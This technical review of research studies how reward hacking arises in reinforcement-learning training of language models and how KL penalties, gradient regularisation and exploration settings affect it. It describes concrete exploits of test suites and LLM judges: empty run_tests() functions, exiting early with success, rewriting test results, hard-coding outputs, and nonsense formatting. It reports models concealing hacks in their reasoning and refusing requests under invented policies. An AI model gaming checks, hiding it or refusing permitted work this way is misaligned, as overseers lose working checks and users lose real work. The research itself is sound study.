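These thresholds are derived for the running example, and the last two assume large groups. Vojnovic and Yun's formula also implies that the better of two answers ends with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however rare it was at the start. At β = 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's widely used training library TRL, this minimum is 99.8%.

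Software packages may estimate the KL divergence differently, so two recipes with the same β can have penalties of different strengths. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares three common estimates and finds that only half the squared log ratio between the current model and the reference gives the correct gradient on fresh rollouts when placed directly in the objective. The plain log ratio, used the same way, has no effect on average because its expected gradient is zero.

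Resetting the reference model also weakens the penalty. Each time training reaches the optimum and the current model replaces the reference, the exploit's odds can grow by another factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. After $k$ such rounds, the result is the same as training once with $\beta/k$. At $\beta = 0.5$ with the raw reward, an exploit that starts at 0.01 settles at 7% in the first round, 36% in the second and 80% in the third. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that resets help by steering training towards regions where a learned reward model is more accurate. This would not help if the checker reliably accepts an exploit.

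### Why training departs from the optimum

A training run can stop long before it reaches the optimum. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. According to the formula, the success rate should end up close to 100% on any question the model initially solved at least 1% of the time, so the penalty probably didn't limit this run.

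Gradient steps also change the mix of passing responses, which the optimum would preserve. Without a KL penalty, plain gradient steps favour whichever passing response is already more probable. For two passing responses with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a pass rate of $V$, the log of their ratio changes in proportion to

$$(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V).$$

A model of the prompt with honest solutions at probability 0.05 and the exploit at 0.01 can use three options, honest success, the exploit and failure, with one logit each. In this model, by the time 90% of rollouts pass, the exploit's share of passing rollouts has fallen from 17% to about 2%. If the starting probabilities were swapped, its share would end up at about 98%.

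This calculation treats all honest solutions as a single option. If ten different correct programs each had a probability of 0.005 and their own logit, the exploit at 0.01 would be the most probable passing response and would gain on each of them. An exploit that always looks the same may have this advantage over honest solutions that vary.

Dymetman describes a related problem with small penalties. A network may be unable to represent the filtered model, but it can easily produce one passing response over and over. In a toy example with three-token sequences, the network put 97% of its probability on three of the nine valid sequences when β was 0.2, and on just one when β was 0.1. Whether an exploit or a correct answer survives this collapse onto a few responses depends on which is easier to produce reliably.

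### Prompts that share the same weights

The formula treats every prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied how sharing weights affects a wrong answer that the checker accepts on some prompts and rejects on others.

Suppose the checker accepts the wrong answer on a fraction $u$ of prompts, and the model's pass rate is $V$ on every prompt. Before normalisation, the wrong answer's advantage is $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ where the checker rejects it. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and each update carries over equally to all the others, the average push is

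$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

Sharing therefore makes the wrong answer more likely if the checker accepts it on a larger fraction of prompts than the model currently passes. At a pass rate of 50%, sharing amplifies an exploit that works on 60% of prompts and suppresses one that works on 40%. Once the pass rate exceeds 60%, sharing suppresses both, so an exploit can spread early in training and decline later. The checker never rejects an exploit that works on every prompt, so rejections can't make it less likely.

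In a real model, prompts count more if the model often answers them incorrectly or if their updates have similar effects on the weights. An exploit that works on few prompts can still grow if the model mostly tries it on those prompts.

In the LeetCode environment of *Steering RL Training*, an empty `run_tests()` function passes on practically every problem, so this mechanism should amplify it. Hard-coded answers to one problem's tests fail on other problems, so training on the other problems should discourage them. These are inferences, since Li, Pandey and Chen did not study that environment.

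### The multiplication experiment

Li, Pandey and Chen tested the mechanism on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. The model had to answer with two digits, so there were only 100 possible responses and the researchers could calculate each one's probability exactly. The model was a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. In the main experiment, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on every prompt. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of checker errors the same.

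They planted these wrong answers during the supervised training before reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning began, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and on the average prompt, 12.8% of the probability it gave to rewarded answers was on the wrong one. This hacked share would stay the same if reinforcement learning only filtered out failures, so they measured its drift, the final share minus the initial share.

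With GRPO, groups of eight and no KL penalty, the drift was −0.103 when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt and +0.663 when one wrong answer worked on all 64. These are the end points of separate runs. The drift crossed zero when about 27% of prompts shared the same wrong answer. The checker made the same number of errors in every run, so its error rate alone could not predict whether hacking would grow.

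To check whether shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave every prompt its own copy of the network. The link between drift and the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer then almost disappeared. With the wrong answer that worked on every prompt, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy and their hacked share fell.

The size of the training steps also mattered. With exact gradients and the Adam optimiser, the average drift over ten runs was:

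| Learning rate | Wrong answer works on one prompt | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The widely accepted wrong answer did better than the narrowly accepted one at every learning rate, but whether either answer gained or lost share depended on the rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, the widely accepted answer's final hacked share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, so its small average gain there is weak evidence that it tends to spread.

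### When the penalty protects the wrong mix

A KL penalty moves training back towards the formula's optimum, where the policy inherits its hacked share from the reference model. In the multiplication task, when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, raising β to 0.3 changed the drift from −0.104 to zero and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Without the penalty, shared weights suppressed the wrong answers, and the penalty removed that benefit. This β is more than seven times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so the result is little evidence of how much harm a weak penalty would do.

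When a wrong answer works everywhere, inheriting the starting model's hacked share can be better than letting it grow. At a learning rate of 0.003, training without a penalty raised that share from about 13% to over 70%. A strong enough penalty would prevent the increase but would also preserve the initial 13%.

Fixing the checker avoids this trade-off. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two patches that removed the same number of checker errors. The first blocked a wrong answer that had passed on every prompt, and the second blocked wrong answers that had each passed on only one. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% with the first patch and 90.9% with the second, and at 0.003 the gap grew to 38 percentage points. If the result carries over to larger models, a developer with limited time would do better to start with loopholes that work across many tasks.

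This result may not carry over to language models. In this experiment, a shared exploit was the same two-digit string, whereas a language model can express the same trick in many ways. The researchers also planted the exploits, so the model did not have to discover them. The push they derived is only part of the effect of shared weights. Its direction matched that of the exact effect for 70% of the individual prompts they checked, and the part it left out was about as large as the push itself.

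### Is hacking inherited or amplified?

Li, Pandey and Chen say their mechanism may explain conflicting results in earlier work. Some studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the hacking already present in the base model. According to Li, Pandey and Chen, Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that up to 20% noise in the checker barely affected validation reward. Chuyifei Zhang (2026) compared leaky and hardened test suites, and the results suggested that the base model had already produced the wrong programs seen after training.

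*Countdown-Code* reports that reinforcement learning greatly amplified hacking that a few examples had introduced during fine-tuning. Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic checker errors could delay learning, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their pattern.

The proposed explanation is that the exploits differed in how widely they worked. The errors in Zhang's test suites were specific to individual tasks, whereas the *Countdown-Code* exploit edits the test file and works on every task. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how widely the exploits worked in either study. Zhang also found no growth in hacking, whereas the multiplication experiment would predict a decline if each exploit worked on only one task.

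Some of the disagreement could also come from how studies measure hacking. Suppose a dataset contains only the two prompts from earlier. Honest solutions have probability 0.05 on one and zero on the other, and an exploit has probability 0.01 on both. Before training, exploits make up 0.02/0.07 of all rewarded responses, or 29%. After training with a small β, nearly every response passes, and exploits make up one sixth of responses to the first prompt and almost all responses to the second. The combined share doubles to 58%, even though the exploit's share of rewarded responses has not changed on either prompt. A study that pools its prompts would report amplification, while one that compares each prompt with its own starting point would report inheritance.

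## What happened in experiments when the KL penalty was weakened or removed?

According to the formulas for the running example, penalties of the size developers use should delay an exploit only slightly, and results from experiments on programming tasks are broadly consistent with this. The closest test is in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 paper by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained four models on hackable programming problems with KL coefficients β of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to hack with most of these values.

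### Programming problems with three loopholes

Golechha and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that learns to hack also misbehaves in unrelated situations, as Anthropic had reported in 2025. Their comparison of KL penalties is a side result, apparently based on one run for each combination of model and β.

They trained two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) on problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition tasks. They filtered out easy problems until Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5% on the rest, so honest successes were probably rare, as in the running example.

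Three exploits worked in the environment. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed every test result to a pass. A rollout earned one point for putting its reasoning in the required format and four more if it also passed the tests. Training used DAPO.

The system prompt described the exploits in detailed English and told the model not to use them. This made the exploits much easier to discover, so the runs mostly measure how much training amplifies their use.

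In another sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the researchers added a β of 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the exploits, from full code to subtle hints. The model hacked sooner and more consistently at lower β. This ordering is more credible than one from a single pair of runs because the researchers tested each β with several prompts. Two separate runs on the 7-billion-parameter model differed only in β (0 and 0.02) and had similar hacking rates.

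The theory predicts this ordering, but with a very small effect. With GRPO's normalised advantages and its KL estimate, the exploit in the running example takes about 1% longer to reach one half at β = 0.02, and about 5% longer at β = 0.1. Ordinary variation between runs would hide delays that small. Either the two-token example misses part of the penalty's effect or chance contributed to the ordering.

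Six more runs on the 7-billion-parameter model kept β at 0.02 and changed a line in the system prompt. One version asked the model to hack, another told it not to, and another described hacking as misaligned. The model learned to hack in all six runs despite the KL penalty, and it did so soonest when the prompt encouraged hacking.

Across the study, models trained with a KL penalty more often hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning.

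### Removing the penalty was not always enough

For another set of runs, the researchers left the exploits out of the prompt and instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the exploits. They ran each model twice, always with β = 0. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did, even though the researchers had also raised the upper clip bound and the group size to encourage exploration.

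Because of a configuration mistake, the researchers also ran a version that combined the documents with the prompt describing the exploits, and all four models learned to hack. The earlier runs had not limited how far the GPT-OSS models could drift, but those models probably sampled the exploits too rarely for training to amplify them.

Some runs learned to hack and then lost the ability. In the main sweep, this happened to one run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The clearest case was the same Olmo model on APPS, an easier set of programming problems. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern.

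These collapses make final hacking rates hard to compare. A run that ends while its reward is near zero has a low final hacking rate, which a reader could wrongly credit to the KL penalty. The step at which the hacking rate first passed 50% would still be informative for such a run.

### When a language model judges the answers

Removing the penalty had a much larger effect in one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One version used a rule to compare the final answer with the correct one. The other used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was given the problem, the correct answer and the response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5.

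They compared training without regularisation, training with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, and their own method, gradient regularisation. The figures are accuracies on test problems, checked against the true answers:

| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
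| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no regularisation, the larger model ended up far worse than it started. The researchers read outputs from models that had hacked the judge and found excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores. Adding the KL penalty raised the larger model's accuracy with the judge to 55.5%, still well below the 72.4% it reached with the rule and the same penalty.

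The smaller model gained only 3.5 points from the KL penalty under the judge. The standard deviation over three runs was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it, so the gain could be chance. The larger model apparently had one run per setting, so the strongest evidence here that a KL penalty prevents hacking comes from a single pair of runs. The gap between those two runs was more than 50 points, though, which is hard to attribute to noise.

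Training made only one update on each batch, so clipping was inactive while exploits of the judge became dominant, and a tighter upper clip bound could not have slowed them.

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty left the larger model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the smaller model's by 8 points. The researchers took a conservative value of β from their experiments with human-feedback training and did not tune it for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

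The rule-based reward still gave up to 3 of its 5 points for passing formatting checks, so a well-formatted wrong answer could earn more than half the maximum. Without regularisation, the smaller model focused on these easy points at the expense of accuracy, which Ackermann and colleagues consider a kind of reward hacking. It is milder than fooling the judge, since accuracy still rose from 3.0% to 52.1%.

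They apply the same term to a result on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%. Training may well have favoured easier questions at the expense of hard ones, but there is no sign that the model exploited the checker.

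### How gradient regularisation works

Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits of an imperfect reward often sit on narrow peaks. A judge may give full marks to one odd arrangement of brackets and low marks to a slightly different one, whereas a correct solution stays correct if the model rewords it. Their method therefore steers training towards broad peaks, where small changes to the model's weights barely affect the reward. Instead of penalising distance from a reference model, it penalises the squared length of the gradient:

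$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Suppose two peaks are equally high, but the reward curves 100 times more sharply around one of them. At the same small distance from the top, the slope is 100 times steeper on the sharp peak, so the penalty is 10,000 times larger. Training is noisy and rarely stays exactly at the top of a peak, so the penalty favours the broad one.

Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would be expensive, so the method approximates it with a trial step:

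1. Compute the ordinary gradient $g_1$ on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights by a tiny amount $\delta g_1$ in the direction that lowers the reward.
3. Compute a second gradient $g_2$ there, using the same responses.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with

$$g=g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\delta}(g_2-g_1).$$

In the mathematics experiments, γ and δ were both 0.001, so this expression reduces to $g_2$, and each update used the gradient from a slightly worse version of the model. If the two gradients nearly agree, the region is flat and the method has little effect, whereas on a sharp peak they differ a lot.

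The method adds little computation. On MATH, it increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while sampling the responses took an average of 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy in every column of the table. Part of the gain may come from its higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the other methods. The researchers also tried the higher rate without regularisation, so the comparison with unregularised training is fairer than the one with the KL penalty. They also found that the gradient norm rose as the smaller model began to hack the judge, which supports their account of sharp peaks.

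Gradient regularisation may not work against exploits in a test suite. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour flat but incorrect peaks and even cause hacking, although they did not observe this. An empty `run_tests()` function passes whatever the rest of the response looks like, so its peak is probably broad. A solution to a hard programming problem fails if a single line is wrong, so gradient regularisation could favour the exploit instead. Nobody in these studies tested the method on programming tasks with loopholes.

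### Why resetting the reference model can help

Ackermann and colleagues also studied resetting the KL penalty's reference model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model, with a larger "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. They reset the reference model every 200 steps.

After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient norm spiked. Once the reward levelled off, both the gradient norm and the reward model's error on the current summaries fell. The next round then started from a region where the reward model was more accurate. The researchers conclude that resets regularise the gradient indirectly, if training continues for some time after the reward stops rising.

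In theory, five full rounds of training at β = 0.3, with the reference model reset after each, end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06. When the researchers compared the two after about 1,200 steps, both scored about the same on the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher on the gold model. Gradually lowering β with a fixed reference also helped, though less than resets did. Two runs can therefore reach the same training reward with different amounts of reward hacking.

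By the gold model's scores, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat human-written summaries 78.1% of the time when trained with resets and 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained nothing from resets.

Results were similarly mixed when the researchers trained on general instructions, tuning each method's strength and stopping each run early. A 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. At all three model sizes tested, the win rate was higher with the KL penalty than with no penalty. All these experiments used learned reward models rather than test suites.

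### A judge that the penalty did not protect

In another study with a language-model judge, the KL penalty made almost no difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow general instructions, a task with no answer to check. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored each response from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The researchers had fine-tuned this judge to imitate the scores of a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they also used to measure true quality.

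As training went on, the judge's scores rose while those of GPT-OSS-120B fell. In each of the later runs, with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the model hacked the judge in much the same way as it had without a penalty.

In this study, the quality of the reward mattered more than β. Larger judges, in a range from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed hacking and raised the peak in true quality, although hacking was severe by the end of every run.

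Liu and colleagues note that their result agrees with a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which also compared a trained reward model with a gold standard. In that study, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. The work was published before developers of reasoning models began to drop the penalty, and it concerned reward models, the setting for which the penalty was designed.

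A gold-standard judge can also give high scores to reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, using a judge that reasoned before scoring, the model eventually produced responses that refused the request, cited an invented policy against it and praised the refusal. The gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored these responses highly too. Its scores rose slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, so the run would look like a success if measured only by the gold score.

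### Distance and direction

One objection to KL penalties is that they limit how far a model moves but not in which direction. In the running example, raising an exploit's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 adds about 1.6 to the KL divergence, and so does raising the probability of an equally rare honest solution by the same amount. At β = 0.02, the penalty for either change is about 0.03.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) make this objection and propose SignCert-PO, a method that tries to control direction. For each response, it estimates how easily an error in the reward model could flip the sign of the advantage, which would make training reinforce a response it should discourage, or discourage one it should reinforce.

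A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, $h_j$, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. If $\bar h$ is the average of these lists over the group, the smallest change in the weights that flips the sign of the advantage has size

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

A response is therefore fragile if its advantage is small or if it is unusual for the reward model. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\kappa/\Delta_j$, where the threshold κ depends on the other responses in the batch. A response keeps half its advantage when $\Delta_j$ is twice κ. When $\Delta_j$ is below κ, the factor is negative, so the advantage changes sign.

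The SignCert-PO experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr.GRPO did best with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.01, out of six values tried from 0 to 0.2. Even at that value, its win rate peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. With the same β, SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%.

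The reward model's accuracy also differed between the two methods when the model had moved equally far from its starting point. As the KL divergence grew, accuracy fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO, no better than guessing, but stayed at around 60% under SignCert-PO. The direction of movement therefore mattered, which is consistent with the objection.

How far the policy moved from the reference model also mattered. At β = 0.005, SignCert-PO again did better than Dr.GRPO, but at 0.001 the gold score collapsed with both methods. Choosing better update directions did not prevent the collapse once the KL penalty was too weak, and Ono and colleagues describe SignCert-PO and the KL penalty as complementary.

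The sweep by Ono and colleagues may understate how well the KL penalty works, because they tested no β between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues searched between 0.03 and 0.08 for the same task and model size and reached 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also had more than twice as much data for training the reward model, which probably explains part of the difference. When Ono and colleagues gave their reward model five times as much data and tuned β again, Dr.GRPO ended at 63.3% instead of 21.0%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the original amount of data, where the best β was 0.1, SignCert-PO did not improve on Dr.GRPO.

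SignCert-PO cannot replace the KL penalty when a program such as a test suite computes the reward, because the program has no learned weights to perturb. A test suite also passes the same exploit every time, so nothing flags that reward as doubtful.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Reward | Values of β | Effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | tests with three loopholes | 0 to 0.1 | later hacking, but most runs still hacked |
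| Ackermann and colleagues | 1.5B judge | 0 and 0.05 | large gain for one model, little for the other |
| Ackermann and colleagues | rule | 0 and 0.05 | no gain, or lower accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | 14B judge | 0 to 0.1 | similar hacking throughout |
| Ono and colleagues | learned reward model | 0 to 0.2 | best at 0.01, but still severe hacking |

The type of reward explains part of the pattern. When only the exploit can pass a test suite, it gets a reward of 1 and every honest attempt gets 0. A judge also gives good scores to honest answers, so the exploit may score only slightly higher. An exploit that starts at a probability of 0.01 ends up in most responses if β is below about 0.22 times the difference in raw reward between the exploit and honest responses.

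Suppose a judge's scores run from 0 to 2, and it gives an exploit 2 and honest answers an average of 1.9. The threshold is then 0.022, and a penalty of 0.05 holds the exploit at 7% of answers. Without a penalty, this small difference in score would eventually let the exploit take over. On questions the model can't solve, the difference is close to 2, and the same penalty does almost nothing to limit the exploit. This could be why the KL penalty preserved much of the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K but not all of it.

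Exploits of learned rewards can also take a model much further from its reference. In experiments by Ono and colleagues, Dr.GRPO's gold score peaked at a KL divergence of around 100, for summaries of at most 53 tokens. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 100 is 5 points of reward, compared with at most 0.23 for the exploit in the running example. A judge that gives partial credit can lead a model step by step to strange text that the reference model would almost never write, and such text incurs a large KL penalty. An exploit in a test suite may need only a few ordinary lines of code, so its penalty can be small.

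Normalisation may explain why a penalty of 0.05 helped against one judge and not the other, which these arguments don't. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, whose normalisation weakens the penalty as the scores in a group converge. When the standard deviation is 0.05 points, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.005 on the raw scores. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr.GRPO, so their penalty kept its full strength. But the tasks and judges also differed, and neither study varied the normalisation.

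All the β values that Golechha and colleagues tested are below 0.22, the lowest of the three thresholds derived for the running example, so the theory does not predict that they would stop hacking. Their results do not show what a β of 0.5 or 1 would do in the same environment, or how much honest learning it would prevent.

The penalty's measured effect can also depend on when training stops. In the running example with the raw reward, a penalty of β = 0.1 cuts the exploit's probability after 50 batches by almost half, from about 54% to 31%. After 200 batches the penalty makes almost no difference, with the probability at 98% with it and nearly 100% without it. The GSM8K accuracies were each measured only at the end of training, so the 55.5% could be a stable level or a point in a slower decline.

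## Do settings chosen for exploration make hacking arrive sooner?

In experiments that recorded when hacking took over, it did so sooner when the model sampled more rollouts per prompt, and much sooner when the model had learned the exploit before. No experiment has isolated the effect of clip-higher, and the closest test of an entropy bonus did not record when hacking took over.

### 325 runs with two loopholes

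Deng and colleagues made the largest set of onset measurements. They used GRPO with 33 different recipes to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They defined onset as the step at which half of the rollouts were hacks.

In 305 of the 325 runs, the model could define its own `run_tests()` function, as in *Steering RL Training*. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the most minimalist code. A solution that passed only those examples still earned the full reward, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs.

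Deng and colleagues defined a hack more broadly for the `run_tests()` loophole than for the example tests. For `run_tests()`, they included failed attempts and correct solutions that came with a weakened test function. For the example tests, they counted only solutions that passed every example and none of the other tests, so that they wouldn't mistake ordinary bugs for hacks.

Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 made hacking begin sooner. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces.

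In the running example, where the exploit token has probability 0.01 and every honest attempt fails, a group of 16 raises the token's log-odds by 0.074η on average, including the groups that contain no exploit. A group of 64 raises them by 0.133η, 1.8 times as much. Once half of the rollouts are exploits, group size makes almost no difference, so larger groups should mainly speed up the early part of the exploit's rise.

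Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt also quadruples the number of rollouts per step, from 256 to 1,024 at the usual 16 prompts. According to the formula, the exploit then spreads less than twice as fast per step, so hacking begins after fewer steps but more total rollouts.

The learning rate also changed onset markedly. Most recipes used 7 × 10⁻⁵, but one used 3 × 10⁻⁵, and its median onset was exactly the same in every set of real runs and in the simulations. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset when hacking never takes over, which probably explains the identical medians. If so, cutting the learning rate by more than half delayed hacking past the end of training, though it would also have slowed honest learning.

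A higher hacking rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset. In the runs with example tests, for instance, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were common at first, and blatant hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still dominated eventually.

Deng and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 in most runs and 0.01 in some, but they do not report whether hacking began sooner with one value than the other. They did not vary the upper clip bound or entropy control in any of their recipes.

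### Predicting onset with a simulator

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, tracks how often the model would give a correct, hacked or other response to each prompt, and ignores the text of the responses:

1. Estimate the three probabilities for each prompt from rollouts of the untrained model.
2. Take the prompts scheduled for the next step and draw responses at random from these probabilities.
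3. Compare each response's reward with the rest of its group, as GRPO does.
4. Shift the log-odds of correct and hacked responses on every prompt, including those not in the batch.
5. Repeat until the end of training and record when half of the responses are hacks.

The fourth step depends on numbers fitted to real training runs. For each prompt, these numbers measure how strongly a rewarded hack or correct answer on that prompt affects other prompts, and how strongly other prompts affect it. Because the draws are random, repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of onset steps.

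The simulator's average error in predicting onset was 11.3%. Training with the target recipe five times and using the median onset to predict five further runs gave an error of 23.5%. Because onset varies this much between runs of the same recipe, a single pair of runs is weak evidence about any setting.

The fitted numbers also show which prompts hacking spreads from most. The highest-ranked prompt was a grid-colouring problem, where the hacked solution returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

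Deng and colleagues then designed several orders for the training prompts by hand and trained with the four that the simulator rated best. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The rate of correct, unhacked solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, though part of that gain may come from the longer training before onset.

One of the ordinary orders started with the easiest problems, a common choice when training reasoning models, and led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come last, when few correct solutions remain to compete with the hacks.

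### Raising the clip bound to get models to hack

The most direct evidence on clip-higher comes from Golechha and colleagues, who wanted their models to hack. When they stopped describing the exploits in the prompt, they raised both ε_high and the group size above the values in their earlier runs to encourage exploration. In those runs, only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

This result cannot show what the clip bound contributed. A larger group makes a rare exploit more likely to appear, so the group size alone might explain the result. The earlier runs also used a prompt that described the exploits and models that had not been trained on documents about them. Isolating the clip bound would have required a second set of runs with the same documents, prompt and group size but the original ε_high.

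The higher bound may have had no effect. The rollouts came from a model one step behind the one being trained. If training made one update per batch and each update raised the exploit token's probability by 10%, its probability ratio would be about 1.1 when the rollout reached the trainer, so a bound of 1.2 or higher would not have clipped it. With several updates per batch or larger steps, the bound could have mattered.

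The failures of the GPT-OSS models are more informative. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents very rarely hacked unless the prompt described the exploit, and raising the clip bound cannot amplify an exploit that the model never samples.

The GPT-OSS models are not generally resistant to hacking. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without a KL penalty and without telling them about any exploit. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. In one environment, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

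Yudelson and Ivanov also changed the mix of tasks during training to encourage exploration, but they report no comparison with runs that kept the mix fixed. Their tasks offered a wider variety of exploits than the three in Golechha and colleagues' environment, which may be why GPT-OSS found some. Kimi hacked less readily at the start and never found an exploit in one set of bug-fixing tasks, although Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good hyperparameters for it.

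### When hacking hardly spread at all

In *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit and trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits, and different hyperparameters.

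In one example run, the gap between the exploitable checker's rewards and the secure checker's grew five times more slowly than the reward. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because many of the "hacks" were genuine attempts with bugs that an incomplete set of tests missed. EleutherAI gives no results for individual hyperparameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about which settings matter. But it shows that a training recipe can allow exploits without hacking becoming dominant in a practical amount of training.

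The same model family hacked within about 100 steps in *Steering RL Training*. One plausible reason for the difference is that the exploit there works on more problems. Defining `run_tests()` passes on practically every LeetCode problem, whereas EleutherAI gave each of its 26 exploit types its own checker, so an exploit that passes on one problem may fail on most others. This explanation would fit the multiplication experiment, but no one has tested it in EleutherAI's environment.

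EleutherAI suspects that the model family also matters. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. Without being asked to hack, GPT-OSS-20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

### How common the exploit is at the start

Exploration settings can bring hacking forward by making a rare exploit appear more often. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) estimates how much this might matter. Prime Intellect, a company that provides training infrastructure, asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. Each word had its own run of up to 100 steps:

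| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

At step 100, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still becoming more common. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it. For words with a starting rate above about 1%, it estimates that doubling that rate makes the hack arrive three to five steps sooner.

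By this estimate, raising the sampling temperature to 1.2, which doubles the probability of an exploit from 1% to 2%, would make hacking that otherwise starts after 18 steps start about a fifth sooner. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest it would start in half the time. Both figures are extrapolations, because neither experiment changed the temperature.

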